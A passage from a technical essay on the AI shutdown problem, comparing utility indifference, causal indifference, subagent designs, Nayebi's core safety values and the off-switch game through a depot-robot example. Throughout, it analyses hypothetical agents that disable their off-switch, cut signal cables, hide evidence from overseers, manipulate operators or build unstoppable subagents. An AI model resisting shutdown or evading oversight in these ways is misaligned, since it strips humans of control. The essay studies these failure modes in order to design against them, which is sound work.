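Engineers might well tie the payoff to a record anyway, because a program can read the lamp's circuit directly but has to infer what the foreman did. Soares and colleagues do something similar in their model. They define "Press" as a set of observations, and the agent's shutdown utility applies if its observation is in this set. This choice doesn't affect their results, because their agent always observes the true state of the button. It makes a large difference if the sensor can fail, because an agent that has disabled its sensor never makes an observation in the set, so its normal utility applies however often the programmers press the button.

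Suppose two robots have dead lamps and neither can reach the switch. The press-based robot's payoff depends on whether the foreman has pressed the switch, and the lamp-based robot's depends on whether the lamp has lit.

| c | Press-based robot | Lamp-based robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pays up to 0.2 to repair the lamp | Refuses a free repair, and would pay up to 0.8 to break a working lamp |
| 10 | Pays up to 1 | Pays nothing, either to repair or to break it |
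| 20 | Pays up to 2 | Pays up to 1 |

For the press-based robot, a repair is worth the value of information, which is the smaller of pc and 10(1 − p). The lamp-based robot gets 10 for certain while its lamp is dead and 9 + 0.1c once the lamp works, so a repair changes its expected payoff by p(c − 10). With c = 2, it would give up 0.8 to cut the cable, the same amount the press-based robot would give up to disable the switch. For the lamp-based robot, cutting the cable and disabling the switch are the same act. When it gives up payoff for a repair at c = 20, it does so because it gains when the lamp lights, not to get information. If it could light the lamp itself, it would do that and collect 20 without any press.

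A payoff can avoid this without depending on facts beyond the agent's reach. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, represent an event by a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the event happened given everything the agent has observed and done. If the depot's engineers defined a press this way, a dead lamp would leave the figure at 0.1 instead of lowering it to 0. A robot that worked with the lamp dead would then get credit for 0.9 × 10 = 9, and would have the same reason to repair the lamp as the press-based robot. The engineers would need sound estimates of how often the foreman presses and how often lamps fail.

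Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's choices can't change its expected probability. A press that may have happened an hour ago is unriggable, while one that may happen at ten is riggable. They illustrate the problem with riggable events using a robot at a concert venue, whose job is to hand out wristbands at the door to people who look old enough to drink and later to serve drinks at the bar. If it is rewarded only for checking people correctly, it gives wristbands to those who look old enough. If it is rewarded only for serving people with wristbands and refusing the rest, it serves correctly. When the designers add the two rewards together, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Once the robot gains by handing out wristbands, they no longer serve their purpose of identifying who is over 18.

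### The standard correction, and what it cancels

A fixed c has to match the value of a day's work, which changes. Armstrong proposed letting the agent work out the matching award for itself, and Soares and colleagues apply the idea, known as utility indifference, to their model. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility, U_S its utility for shutting down properly, and a the action it takes before it learns whether there has been a press. If there has been none, it gets U_N. If there has been one, it gets U_S + f(a), where

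f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the normal utility the agent expects if it does a and no press comes, and E[U_S | press; a] is the shutdown utility it expects if it does a and a press comes. After a press, then, the agent can expect

E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a].

The shutdown terms cancel, so the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one. The expected utility of a is therefore E[U_N | no press; a], however likely a press is.

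The agent does shut down after a press, because its earlier action has already settled f(a) and its remaining choice affects only U_S. It also won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. But before a press, it plans exactly as a normal maximiser would if it were sure that no press was coming. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief, and explain it with a bet. Someone whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, even without believing that it will land tails, because losing the bet doesn't change their reward.

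At the depot, suppose that c = 10, the lamp is dead, repairing it would reduce the robot's payoff by 0.3, and the switch is out of the robot's reach. The uncorrected press-based robot gets 9.7 if it repairs the lamp and 9 if it doesn't, so it repairs it. With the correction, the robot gets 10 if it leaves the lamp dead and the foreman doesn't press. If he does press, it keeps working without knowing, which is worth 0, but the correction adds 10 to compensate it in full for missing the press. If it repairs the lamp, it gets 9.7 with or without a press. So it leaves the lamp dead, and it would do so even if the repair reduced its payoff by only 0.0003.

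Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Anything that makes the agent worse at shutting down lowers the expected value of U_S and raises the correction by the same amount, so an agent that could rewrite its own code would not keep its shutdown function. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button took any extra effort, the agent wouldn't do it, however much harm the machines would cause by running on. Soares and colleagues see this as a conflict between two of their own desiderata, because an agent can't behave exactly like a normal maximiser until the button is pressed and also give something up beforehand to prepare for the press.

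An imperfect lamp gives the corrected robot a reason to disable it, not merely to neglect it. Suppose the lamp is right 95% of the time. When it lights, the robot stops, because the switch has probably been pressed and the correction no longer depends on what the robot does. On days without a press, false alarms reduce the robot's expected payoff to 9.5. If the lamp were disabled, the robot would work through all those days and get 10. At nine o'clock, then, it would give up as much as 0.5 on those days to disable the lamp. It would give up just as much to eliminate the false alarms, but nothing to detect the presses that the lamp misses.

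A fixed equalising constant, such as c = 10 at the depot, has the opposite strengths. The constant doesn't go up when the robot misses a press, so the robot loses the full 10 if it misses one, and a working lamp keeps its value of 1. But the constant stops making the robot indifferent to a press when the value of its work changes. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown. If a rush order made the day's work worth 20, the depot robot would expect to lose 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1 through a press, and would give up 0.5 to disable the switch. On a slack day worth only 4, it would gain 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 by pressing the switch itself, minus whatever it gave up to do so.

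The correction has a second flaw. The agent evaluates each action by supposing that the button won't be pressed, so it can improve its prospects by arranging for a press whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then no press means heads and it expects 10, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove any mechanism that pressed the button after heads. If its programmers were likely to shut it down on what it counted as very good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers. The correction was supposed to remove the control incentive, but the agent again has a reason to control the button. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might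 help. Causal indifference follows this suggestion by having the agent plan as though nothing it does could affect the press.

### What obedience, vigilance and caution guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that a utility-indifferent agent may have no reason to preserve equipment that it uses only when shutting down, to make sure that it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that can't be shut down. Giving the shutdown equipment a second use might solve the first problem. If the cable from the switch also carried a signal showing when the conveyor was running, the depot robot would mend the cable because it needed that signal for its work. This would fail if the robot could easily restore the conveyor signal without restoring the signal from the switch.

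Carey and Everitt don't begin with the agent's incentives. They ask what an agent's behaviour must be like for the human to come to no harm. In their model the agent makes a first decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. The system, along with any subagents, then shuts down or keeps running. One of their examples is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could steer a user away from ending the conversation, or could open a new chat window after the user has ended it. They define three properties:

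- *Obedience.* If the human requested shutdown, the system would certainly shut down. This has to hold even if the human would never in fact make the request.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be worse off if the agent carried on. They may also request it when it isn't needed.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down wouldn't leave the human below a neutral level of utility, on average. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

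If an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, the human's expected utility is at least neutral. Whenever the human's information favours shutdown, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good for the human as shutting down. The agent's behaviour is therefore at least as good for the human as always shutting down, which is itself at least neutral because the agent is cautious.

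Carey and Everitt prove another guarantee, which doesn't require caution. Suppose the human came to want different things and gave different instructions as a result, but remained vigilant. An agent will do at least as well for the human as shutdown under every such change if, and only if, it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that only worked out what the human wanted, and shut down whenever that called for it, wouldn't pass this test. Their chatbot could manipulate a user and then do the opposite of what the user asked, and still stop at the right times for the user's present values. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would do worse than shutdown.

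Under this definition of obedience, an agent that is willing to shut down but has a severed cable is disobedient, because the human's request doesn't lead to shutdown. The definition therefore requires a working signal whether or not the agent has any use for the information. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, under which the agent must obey only the requests that actually occur. The depot robot with c = 2 satisfies the weaker form by disabling the switch, since the foreman then never makes a request.

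The foreman's vigilance depends on what he knows, and even a perfect lamp gives him no information. The calculation for disabling the switch also applies to hiding crushed boxes from him so that he sees no reason to press it. If hiding them made a press impossible, the robot with c = 2 would do it whenever that meant giving up less than 0.8. An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press may still cause this kind of harm as a side effect. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the human operator raises the agent's normal reward and can also stop the operator from requesting a shutdown that they want. An agent with either utility indifference or causal indifference manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets, which leaves the operator worse off than if the agent had shut down.

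Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces weak obedience along with vigilance and caution, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, which excludes the case of the severed cable. They also assume that an agent indifferent to the request will leave the human vigilant, which their manipulation example violates.

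They propose letting the agent maximise its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also rules out trading safety against the task, but it does this by ranking them, so that the agent compares actions by its safety utilities first and uses its task utility only to break ties. The paper proves that in a single-step problem such an agent waits for the human and preserves the switch, even where a plain reward maximiser wouldn't. At the depot, an absolute priority of this kind would outweigh any number of parcels. Soares and colleagues had already warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, since it might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down, as the depot robot would if it tested its lamp all day instead of sorting parcels.

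Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution are difficult constraints to impose, because both refer to what the human really values, and a designer who could write that down could simply have the agent maximise it. Obedience doesn't refer to the human's values. It does require the agent to understand what counts as shutting down, which is hard for a system that runs a power grid or has handed its work to other agents. But a designer could require both obedience and a working cable without first specifying what the foreman wants.

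## Can an agent be designed to watch the switch without trying to move it?

The depot robot left its switch alone only while the payoff for stopping stayed close to the value of a day's work. Causal indifference is meant to remove the need to keep those two values close. An agent that plans as though it can't affect whether the switch is pressed gains nothing by interfering with it, however much a press would lower its payoff. A press still changes which action is best, so the agent has a reason to find out whether one has happened.

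### Cutting the causes of the press

Take a robot that has to fill a cauldron and has a stop button. It can fill the cauldron, break the button and then fill the cauldron, or press the button itself. It has a causal graph of its situation, in which arrows run to the button from whatever could affect it, including people and the robot's own actions, and from the button to its effects. A causally indifferent robot chooses as follows:

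1. It deletes every arrow into the button.
2. It sets the button to 50% pressed, as if this were an unalterable fact of nature.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the altered graph, where its normal utility applies if there is no press and its shutdown utility applies if there is one.
4. When it sees the real button, it maximises whichever utility now applies.

In the notation of the standard correction, its first action a maximises

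½ E[U_N | do(no press); a] + ½ E[U_S | do(press); a].

Here do(press) means that something outside the graph sets the button to pressed. This differs from learning that somebody pressed it, which would also be evidence about what led them to press it.

At the depot, suppose again that a press may come at ten, and that disabling the switch or pressing it lowers the robot's payoff by 0.5. With c = 2 and a working lamp, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling the switch and pressing it are each worth 5.5, because in the altered graph neither changes the 50% chance of a press. The ordinary robot disabled the switch at c = 2 and pressed it at c = 20, but this one does neither at any c. If the lamp is dead, the robot works without knowing whether the switch has been pressed and expects 5, so it would give up as much as 1 to repair the lamp.

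In the altered graph, the agent also has no motive to build the mechanical arm that pressed the button whenever a coin landed tails. With the arrows cut, the button's state is not evidence about the coin, so the agent's normal utility averages 5 with or without the arm.

The 50% is meant to give the robot a reason to maintain its equipment. Suppose a circuit breaker has failed, and the button can't stop the robot until someone repairs the breaker. If the designers cut the arrows but set the button to "not pressed", the robot leaves the button alone but sees no reason to repair the breaker. If they instead give the button a 50% chance of being pressed, the robot expects to need the breaker half the time and will accept a small loss to repair it.

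However, the breaker and the lamp matter to the robot only because they carry the effects of a press. It has no reason to free a jammed button or unlock the door between the foreman and the switch, because in the altered graph the button goes down half the time whether or not anyone can reach it.

### A fixed weight instead of a false belief

A commenter on the paper by Soares and colleagues proposed a utility function that has much the same effect without altering the agent's beliefs. It uses a fixed constant p. If no one presses the switch, the agent gets (1 − p) times its normal utility, plus p times the best shutdown utility it could still have achieved. If someone presses it, the agent gets p times its shutdown utility, plus (1 − p) times the best normal utility it could still have achieved. The agent gets credit for both possibilities either way, and the press determines only which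 one its next action can affect. It therefore chooses its first action as though it will have to shut down with probability p, however likely a press actually is.

In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that p is redundant, since doubling the shutdown utility has the same effect as doubling the odds of a press. On this view, the 50% sets how much weight the agent gives to preparing for a press relative to getting on with the work, and isn't really a belief about how likely a press is.

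Jessica Taylor describes a version with a hidden die in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. With a tiny probability ε the die comes up a, and an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability it comes up b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the die is blank, and the button responds to whoever pushes it. The agent's utility is

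U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b,

where each bracket is 1 if the die came up that way and 0 if not, U_a is the normal utility and U_b the shutdown utility. The agent can know perfectly well that the die is almost always blank and that people control the button. It attaches no value to what happens in those cases, and in the cases it does value, pushing the button or blocking it makes no difference. The construction resembles one in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's about maximising a reward signal without gaining from any change to the program that produces it.

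Taylor expects this agent to gather resources before the button's state is settled and to put off important decisions until afterwards, because of the value of information. If it weighted press and no press equally, it would put them off too readily. Suppose the depot robot could commit at nine to working all day, and would receive a bonus on top of its 10 if no press came. With c = 10 and a true press probability of 0.1, an ordinary robot would commit for a bonus of more than about 1.1, while the robot with equal weights would refuse any bonus below 10.

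### The side bets, the hand and the crowbar

The cauldron version's author has since called it obsolete, because the robot won't make correct side bets on whether anyone will press the button. Suppose the foreman presses the switch on one day in a hundred, the switch always responds to him, and nothing else moves it. With c = 10, this is the most the robot would pay for various offers if it treats the probability of a press as 50%, and if it uses the true figure of 1%.

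| Offer | True value | Robot at 50% | Robot at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket paying 1 if the switch goes down | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A sensor that shows whether it has gone down | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| A ticket paying 1 if the foreman pushes the switch and it goes down | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| A ticket paying 1 if he pushes it and it stays up | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |

Using the true probability corrects the first two rows but makes the last two worse. Cutting the arrows made the switch independent of the foreman, and no choice of probability restores the connection. With the probability set to 1%, the robot would sell the third ticket for a hundredth of its value and pay for the fourth, which can never win. Taylor's criticism applies here too. Setting her weight to the actual probability of a press gives a form of the method in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, and she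 thinks both have the same two problems, the first of which is bad bets.

A robot makes similar bets in ordinary planning. Suppose that lifting a heavy crate gains the robot 1 if it finishes and loses it 3 if a press stops it halfway. It should lift if the chance of a press is below 25%. The robot that assumes a fixed 50% chance never lifts, even when the foreman is on holiday, while the one that assumes 1% always lifts, even when his hand is above the switch. Neither considers the hand when deciding whether to lift, though both stop once they see the switch go down. Neither would take a longer route to avoid treading on a switch left on the floor, because each plans as though its feet can't press the switch.

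A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity* asks for an agent that updates on signs that shutdown is approaching and limits the damage without trying to influence the button. According to the comment, Taylor knew of a version that does this but isn't reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions.

Taylor's second problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. Some of the cases the agent values are ones where people push the button and it doesn't go down. They would then try to stop the agent by other means (Taylor suggests bombs). The agent would do better in these cases if it could prevent that, for example by manipulating people psychologically. At the depot, suppose the foreman would fetch a crowbar and wreck the robot's motor if the switch stuck, so that the robot would lose its 10. At 50%, hiding the crowbar is worth 0.5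 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05 to the robot. At the true figure, it is worth 0.99 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.1. Persuading the foreman not to try the switch would serve the robot equally well, so it again has a motive to influence whether he presses it.

Using the true figure of 1% also makes the sensor worth only 0.1. The engineers could fix this by raising c to 990, which would make the sensor worth 9.9 while the robot still valued the first ticket at 0.01. This would be reckless in an ordinary robot, which would press the switch at once, but a causally indifferent robot plans as though it can't press it. The engineers would also have to keep the 1% fixed while the robot compared its options. If the figure changed with each action the robot considered, the robot would again gain by making a press more or less likely.

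It is also difficult to prevent the arrows from returning by another route. In the discussion of the fixed-probability utility function, one participant imagined a deal that takes 1 unit of normal utility from the agent and returns 2 if no press comes, when in fact a press is certain. If the return depends on whether people physically push the button, the agent can see that they will and rejects the deal. If it depends on the variable that the designers have disconnected, the agent supposes "no press", expects a net gain of 1, and accepts. The proposed repair was to have the agent assume that nobody else can observe that variable, but its proposer called it hard to set up and horribly hacky.

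### Holding the human's wish fixed instead

The crowbar problem comes from imagining that people push the button and it fails. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes a similar problem for an AI whose goal people may try to change. In worlds where they try and fail, they will try again or panic, so an AI that plans for those worlds is planning for an odd situation. It would be better for the AI to be indifferent between worlds where people make different choices.

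In *Stop button*, the agent treats people's wish to press the button as something it can't influence, but leaves the button connected to that wish. It adds two quantities: whether it would shut down promptly if a human tried to press the button, and how well it would do at its original task if no human tried. This gives the agent a fixed 50% uncertainty about whether it should stop, and it learns about the answer from people's wishes.

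The change gives the agent a reason to keep the whole route from the human to the shutdown working. If the button jams, a human who wants to press it can't, and the agent loses the first quantity. If the agent steps on the button when nobody wants it to stop, it loses the second. It does best when people can press the button but don't have to. In one case from the post, people trust a friendly AI so completely that they decide to destroy its button, and the AI would try to talk them out of it. It would also have a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't reveal that they want to press the button, though the post raises the concern that it might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

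The agent has no such reason to make its other machines stoppable. In another of the post's cases, people press the button and the AI stops, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both quantities are still high. The author attributes this to the lack of a good measure of the agent's impact on the world, and leaves that problem open.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued with the author about whether the value of information would itself lead the agent to mistreat people. Suppose the agent thinks that a coin toss has fixed whether people will want to stop it. It could frighten them to find out which way the coin fell, and if they still didn't reach for the button, it could safely carry on with its task. The author answered that an agent which believes its behaviour has no influence on people's wishes would learn no more by frightening them than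 by watching. The researcher showed that this depended on exactly what the agent believed. If it thought a second coin might start to determine people's wishes at some unknown time, it would have a reason to keep testing whether those wishes still responded to its behaviour.

The two eventually arrived at a version that the critic couldn't immediately break. Its agent is certain that something independent of its behaviour determines, at every moment, whether people want to stop it. Anyone could still win money from it by betting that people would want to stop it as soon as it started acting frighteningly. The critic compared this version with a design already known at MIRI, and judged that the new one gave the agent an incentive to keep the button around but also a less accurate and more brittle picture of the world.

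They also disagreed about whether training could produce such an agent. The author wanted to train it only in simulations that fix people's wishes from outside. The critic expected a capable system to notice that these wishes were the only thing in the simulation that didn't respond to causes in the usual way. In the real world they would respond, so the guarantees from training might fail there. The author thought a neural network could learn the exception, and that an agent which stops soon after someone tries to stop it would have little time to go wrong, but admitted to underestimating the objection. This seems to be the most serious practical doubt about all designs that rely on a false belief. The more accurately an agent models people, the harder it may be to maintain that belief.

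### Two subagents, each certain about the button

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) remove the 50% by building the agent from two subagents. The first maximises the normal utility and plans as though the button will certainly stay up. The second maximises the shutdown utility and plans as though the button will certainly go down. Both plan as though nothing in the world can affect the button. Each can veto any action, and after a veto the agent takes some default action, such as doing nothing.

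The subagents then make a bet. The first agrees to hand over control if the button is pressed and the second agrees to do so if it isn't. Each is sure that its own condition won't be met, so it thinks it has given up nothing. Once they see whether the button has been pressed, the subagent that was right takes control, and so the agent obeys the button. Until then, the vetoes keep both options open. For example, the second subagent would veto building a machine that would pursue the normal goal for ever, because it would expect to do worse than under the default. How much the agent works towards each goal before the press depends on the subagents' bargaining power, which replaces the fixed probability.

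This agent also has a reason to keep its signal accurate, because the signal will settle the bet between its subagents. That reason isn't quite the value of information, since a subagent that is already certain about the button has nothing to learn from the signal. A commenter suggested that the subagents might tamper with the signal, since they are certain only about the button. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the subagents would tamper only to make the signal more accurate, because each expects the button to end up in the state it bet on and could lose only through a false reading.

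Neither subagent cares whether people can reach the button. Another commenter predicted that the button would end up in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors with no humans nearby, since a human could cut the wires or stand in front of the camera. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proposal doesn't try to make the agent keep the button working or protect its operators. They say the agent wouldn't particularly mind killing the operators as a side effect.

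A commenter objected that both subagents would agree to manipulate the button if the AI might win a lottery that gives it control of the button. The example has three equally likely cases. In two, the AI doesn't win, and both subagents get 0 whether the button goes down or stays up. In the third, the AI wins, and the first subagent gets 6 and the second −6. If the winning AI leaves the button up rather than pressing it, the first subagent's average over the cases without a press rises from 0 to 3, and the second's average over the cases with a press rises from −3 to 0. Wentworth and Lorell answered that these averages treat the button's state as evidence about who won, which their cut arrows rule out. The commenter accepted this.

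Other objections have only partial answers. Taylor raised the problem of bad bets again. Wentworth and Lorell replied that some inefficiency may be acceptable in a corrigible agent, but that they would like to avoid it if possible. They would first try adding a third subagent that has the unaltered model of the world and only wants to make money on the agent's internal bets, though they didn't know whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button. Another commenter worried that the second subagent would veto investments. If an action loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step, that subagent, certain of a shutdown at the next step, sees only the loss. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the shutdown utility needn't count the loss in the same way. Designers would still have to write a shutdown utility that allows useful work and gives the second subagent something better than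 the default, because a subagent that was happy doing nothing would veto everything else.

### Valuing a working switch for its own sake

In all these designs, the agent looks after the switch or its signal because of what a press would change. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes access to the switch a value in its own right. The agent has five utilities, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. The first gives it +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without one or switching itself off. The second is

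U₂ = −|E_b[F] − E_b′[F]|,

where F is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The switch works if waiting for the human and being told "off" would in fact lead to a shutdown. The beliefs b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after its action, so U₂ is the change in the probability that the switch works, with a minus sign.

This penalty doesn't shrink when presses are rare. Suppose the chance of a press is one in a thousand, c is 10, and driving over the lamp's cable would lower the chance that the lamp lights after a press from 90% to 80%. A robot that values the lamp only for its information would drive over the cable for any gain above 0.001. Nayebi's agent would incur a penalty of 0.1 for doing the same, at a weight meant to outrank its task, even if it had no use for the information. The agent also doesn't have to hold a false belief about the foreman.

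The guarantees are strongest for a single decision. If the agent learns its utilities with small errors and plans slightly imperfectly, Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the total error. The theorem for many rounds needs a much stronger assumption, that each safety margin exceeds

2B_max γ / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now, and B_max is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task utility. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while B_max is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem as stated therefore covers only very short-sighted agents. Its bound also loosens quickly, since ten rounds at γ = 0.1 multiply the error by about 1.1 billion.

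U₂ also discourages the agent from repairing a broken switch. The vertical bars in U₂ penalise any change in the switch's reliability, including an improvement. If the cable is dead and the robot mends it, the probability that the switch works rises from 0 to 1, and the robot incurs the largest possible penalty. Penalising only decreases would remove this disincentive, but the robot would still need a reason to mend the cable. The causally indifferent robot has one, because it expects to need the cable half the time.

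## Why would an agent let itself be switched off to learn what people want?

The agents described so far ignore why anyone presses the switch. The depot robot stops because its engineers attached an award to stopping, and it doesn't learn from a press whether its work was doing any good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot whose goal is the human's utility, but which is unsure what that utility is. The robot therefore treats a press as evidence that its planned action would have been bad for her.

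### The robot's three choices

Neth illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Let U be how much the booking would be worth to her, which may be less than nothing. Alice knows whether she would like the hotel, but she couldn't write down all her preferences for Rob in advance. Rob moves first and has three choices:

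- *Act.* Rob books the hotel without asking. This choice stands for anything that leaves the human no say, including disabling the off-switch.
- *Stop.* Rob switches itself off and books nothing.
- *Defer.* Rob tells Alice what it proposes and waits. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Rob's payoff is always the same as Alice's:

| | Alice presses the switch | Alice lets Rob go ahead |
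|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Alice's decision matters only if Rob defers to her. In this game Rob can disable the switch without losing any payoff, whereas the depot robot gave up some payoff to disable its switch. If Rob leaves the switch alone, it must have a reason other than avoiding such a loss.

Suppose Rob thinks U could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 0, so Rob would book if deferring weren't an option. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotels she approves of are worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she presses the switch and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than the 10 from booking, so Rob defers.

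The gain of 8 over booking comes entirely from the hotels Alice would have disliked. They make up 40% of the cases and would have left her worse off by 20 on average, which gives 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the line to Alice were dead, Rob could only book or stop, so Rob would give up as much as 8 to repair the line. The depot engineers had to choose an award to produce a motive like this, but Rob's motive comes from the harm a bad booking would do to Alice.

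### Why deferring to a rational human never loses

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when its plan is worth U to her. Deferring then has an expected utility of E[π(U)U], because she gets U if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, by how much this exceeds the better of its other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

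Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}.

The first term in the brackets is what the robot gains by deferring instead of acting, and the second is what it gains by deferring instead of stopping.

In this model, a rational human approves the plan if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. So 1 − π(U) is zero for every good plan, and the first term is the probability of a bad plan times the average harm it would do. The second term is the probability of a good plan times its average benefit. Neither term can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, can't be either. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both terms are above zero and deferring is strictly better than anything else the robot can do. This is the paper's Theorem 1. For the hotel,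 the terms are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 8.

The theorem also rules out any incentive for the robot to switch itself off. If Rob thought that U lay between −60 and 40, booking would be worth −10 on average, and a robot that couldn't ask would stop. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, because there is a 40% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and booking it is worth an average of 20 when she does.

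Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Rob can only book or not book, so it only needs to know whether U is above or below zero, and it can learn that from a rational Alice's decision. Even if Rob knew the exact value of U, it could do no better than 18. Δ is therefore the value of perfect information about U. It has the same form as the value of a clear view of the switch at the depot, which was the smaller of pc and 10(1 − p).

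In Good's theorem, an agent is still free to choose after it observes something, but a robot that defers is bound by the human's answer. If Alice is rational, this makes no difference, because Rob would make the same choice after seeing her answer, but it does matter if her answers can mislead.

Rob also has nothing to gain by preventing a press, which is the main difference between this game and the depot. The foreman's press lowered what the robot could get from 10 to c, so a robot that prevented the press avoided the loss. Alice's press doesn't make the hotel any worse. If she would hate the hotel, she would hate it with the switch disabled too, and disabling the switch would only result in Rob booking it anyway. Rob therefore has an incentive to learn about the press but no incentive to control it.

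This depends on U being fixed before Rob moves. Neth mentions but sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, which could give Rob a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

### Why lightning is different

Now suppose that Alice has no say, but a storm is overhead. If Rob waits before booking, there is a 40% chance that lightning will switch Rob off, whatever the hotel is like. Rob would be switched off as often as when it deferred to Alice. But the storm is equally likely to stop a good booking or a bad one, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once, which is worth 10.

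A robot gains nothing by waiting on a switch that goes off at random. If the robot gets to go ahead with a fixed probability q, waiting is worth qE[U], which can't be more than the larger of E[U], the expected value of acting now, and 0, the value of dropping the plan. The robot is at best indifferent, which happens if E[U] is 0, if the switch is certain to allow a plan with positive E[U], or if it is certain to stop one with negative E[U].

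Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues as essentially this random version of their game, and they compare its outcome to the indifference Soares and colleagues obtained. Their paper, as published in 2017, describes the random version as treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment. The foreman at the depot fits this description, because the robot expected him to press the switch on one day in ten, whatever it was about to do.

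Alice and the storm each stop Rob 40% of the time, but deferring to Alice is worth 18 and waiting under the storm is worth 6. The extra 12 comes from how closely her decisions track what the hotel is worth to her, and it equals the covariance between her approval and U.

### The incentive shrinks as the robot grows confident

Theorem 1 holds however confident the robot is that its plan is good, but the size of the incentive depends heavily on its confidence. Neth considers a Rob that puts U between −10 and 90 and is therefore 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so. Two further ranges of the same width make the pattern clearer:

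| Range of U | Chance that Alice would dislike the hotel | Book | Defer | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

The incentive falls with the square of the chance of a bad booking, because bad bookings become milder as well as rarer. It would fall more slowly if Rob thought a disaster was unlikely but would still be just as bad.

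The theorem assumes that asking doesn't reduce Alice's utility. If the interruption reduces it by 1, Rob still asks in the first two cases but books without asking in the last two. So a robot that has learned a great deal about Alice will have very little reason to keep its line to her working. The depot robot had the same weakness when presses were rare. In Rob's case, though, Alice loses little when it doesn't ask, provided its beliefs are accurate.

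In the extreme case, the robot is certain of U and knows that its plan is worth exactly u. Its incentive then follows directly from the formula for Δ.

- If u is positive, the robot would act if left to itself, and Δ = −u(1 − π(u)). It loses u whenever the human presses the switch.
- If u is negative, the robot would stop if left to itself, and Δ = uπ(u). It loses whenever the human lets it go ahead.

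Neither expression can be above zero, and each equals zero only if the human is certain to make the right decision about this plan. A robot that is certain of U therefore finds deferring optimal only if the human is rational, and even then deferring is no better than deciding for itself. This is the paper's Corollary 1, but the formula printed in its proof assigns the two expressions to the wrong cases. With that formula, Δ would never be negative, however badly the human chose, which contradicts the corollary.

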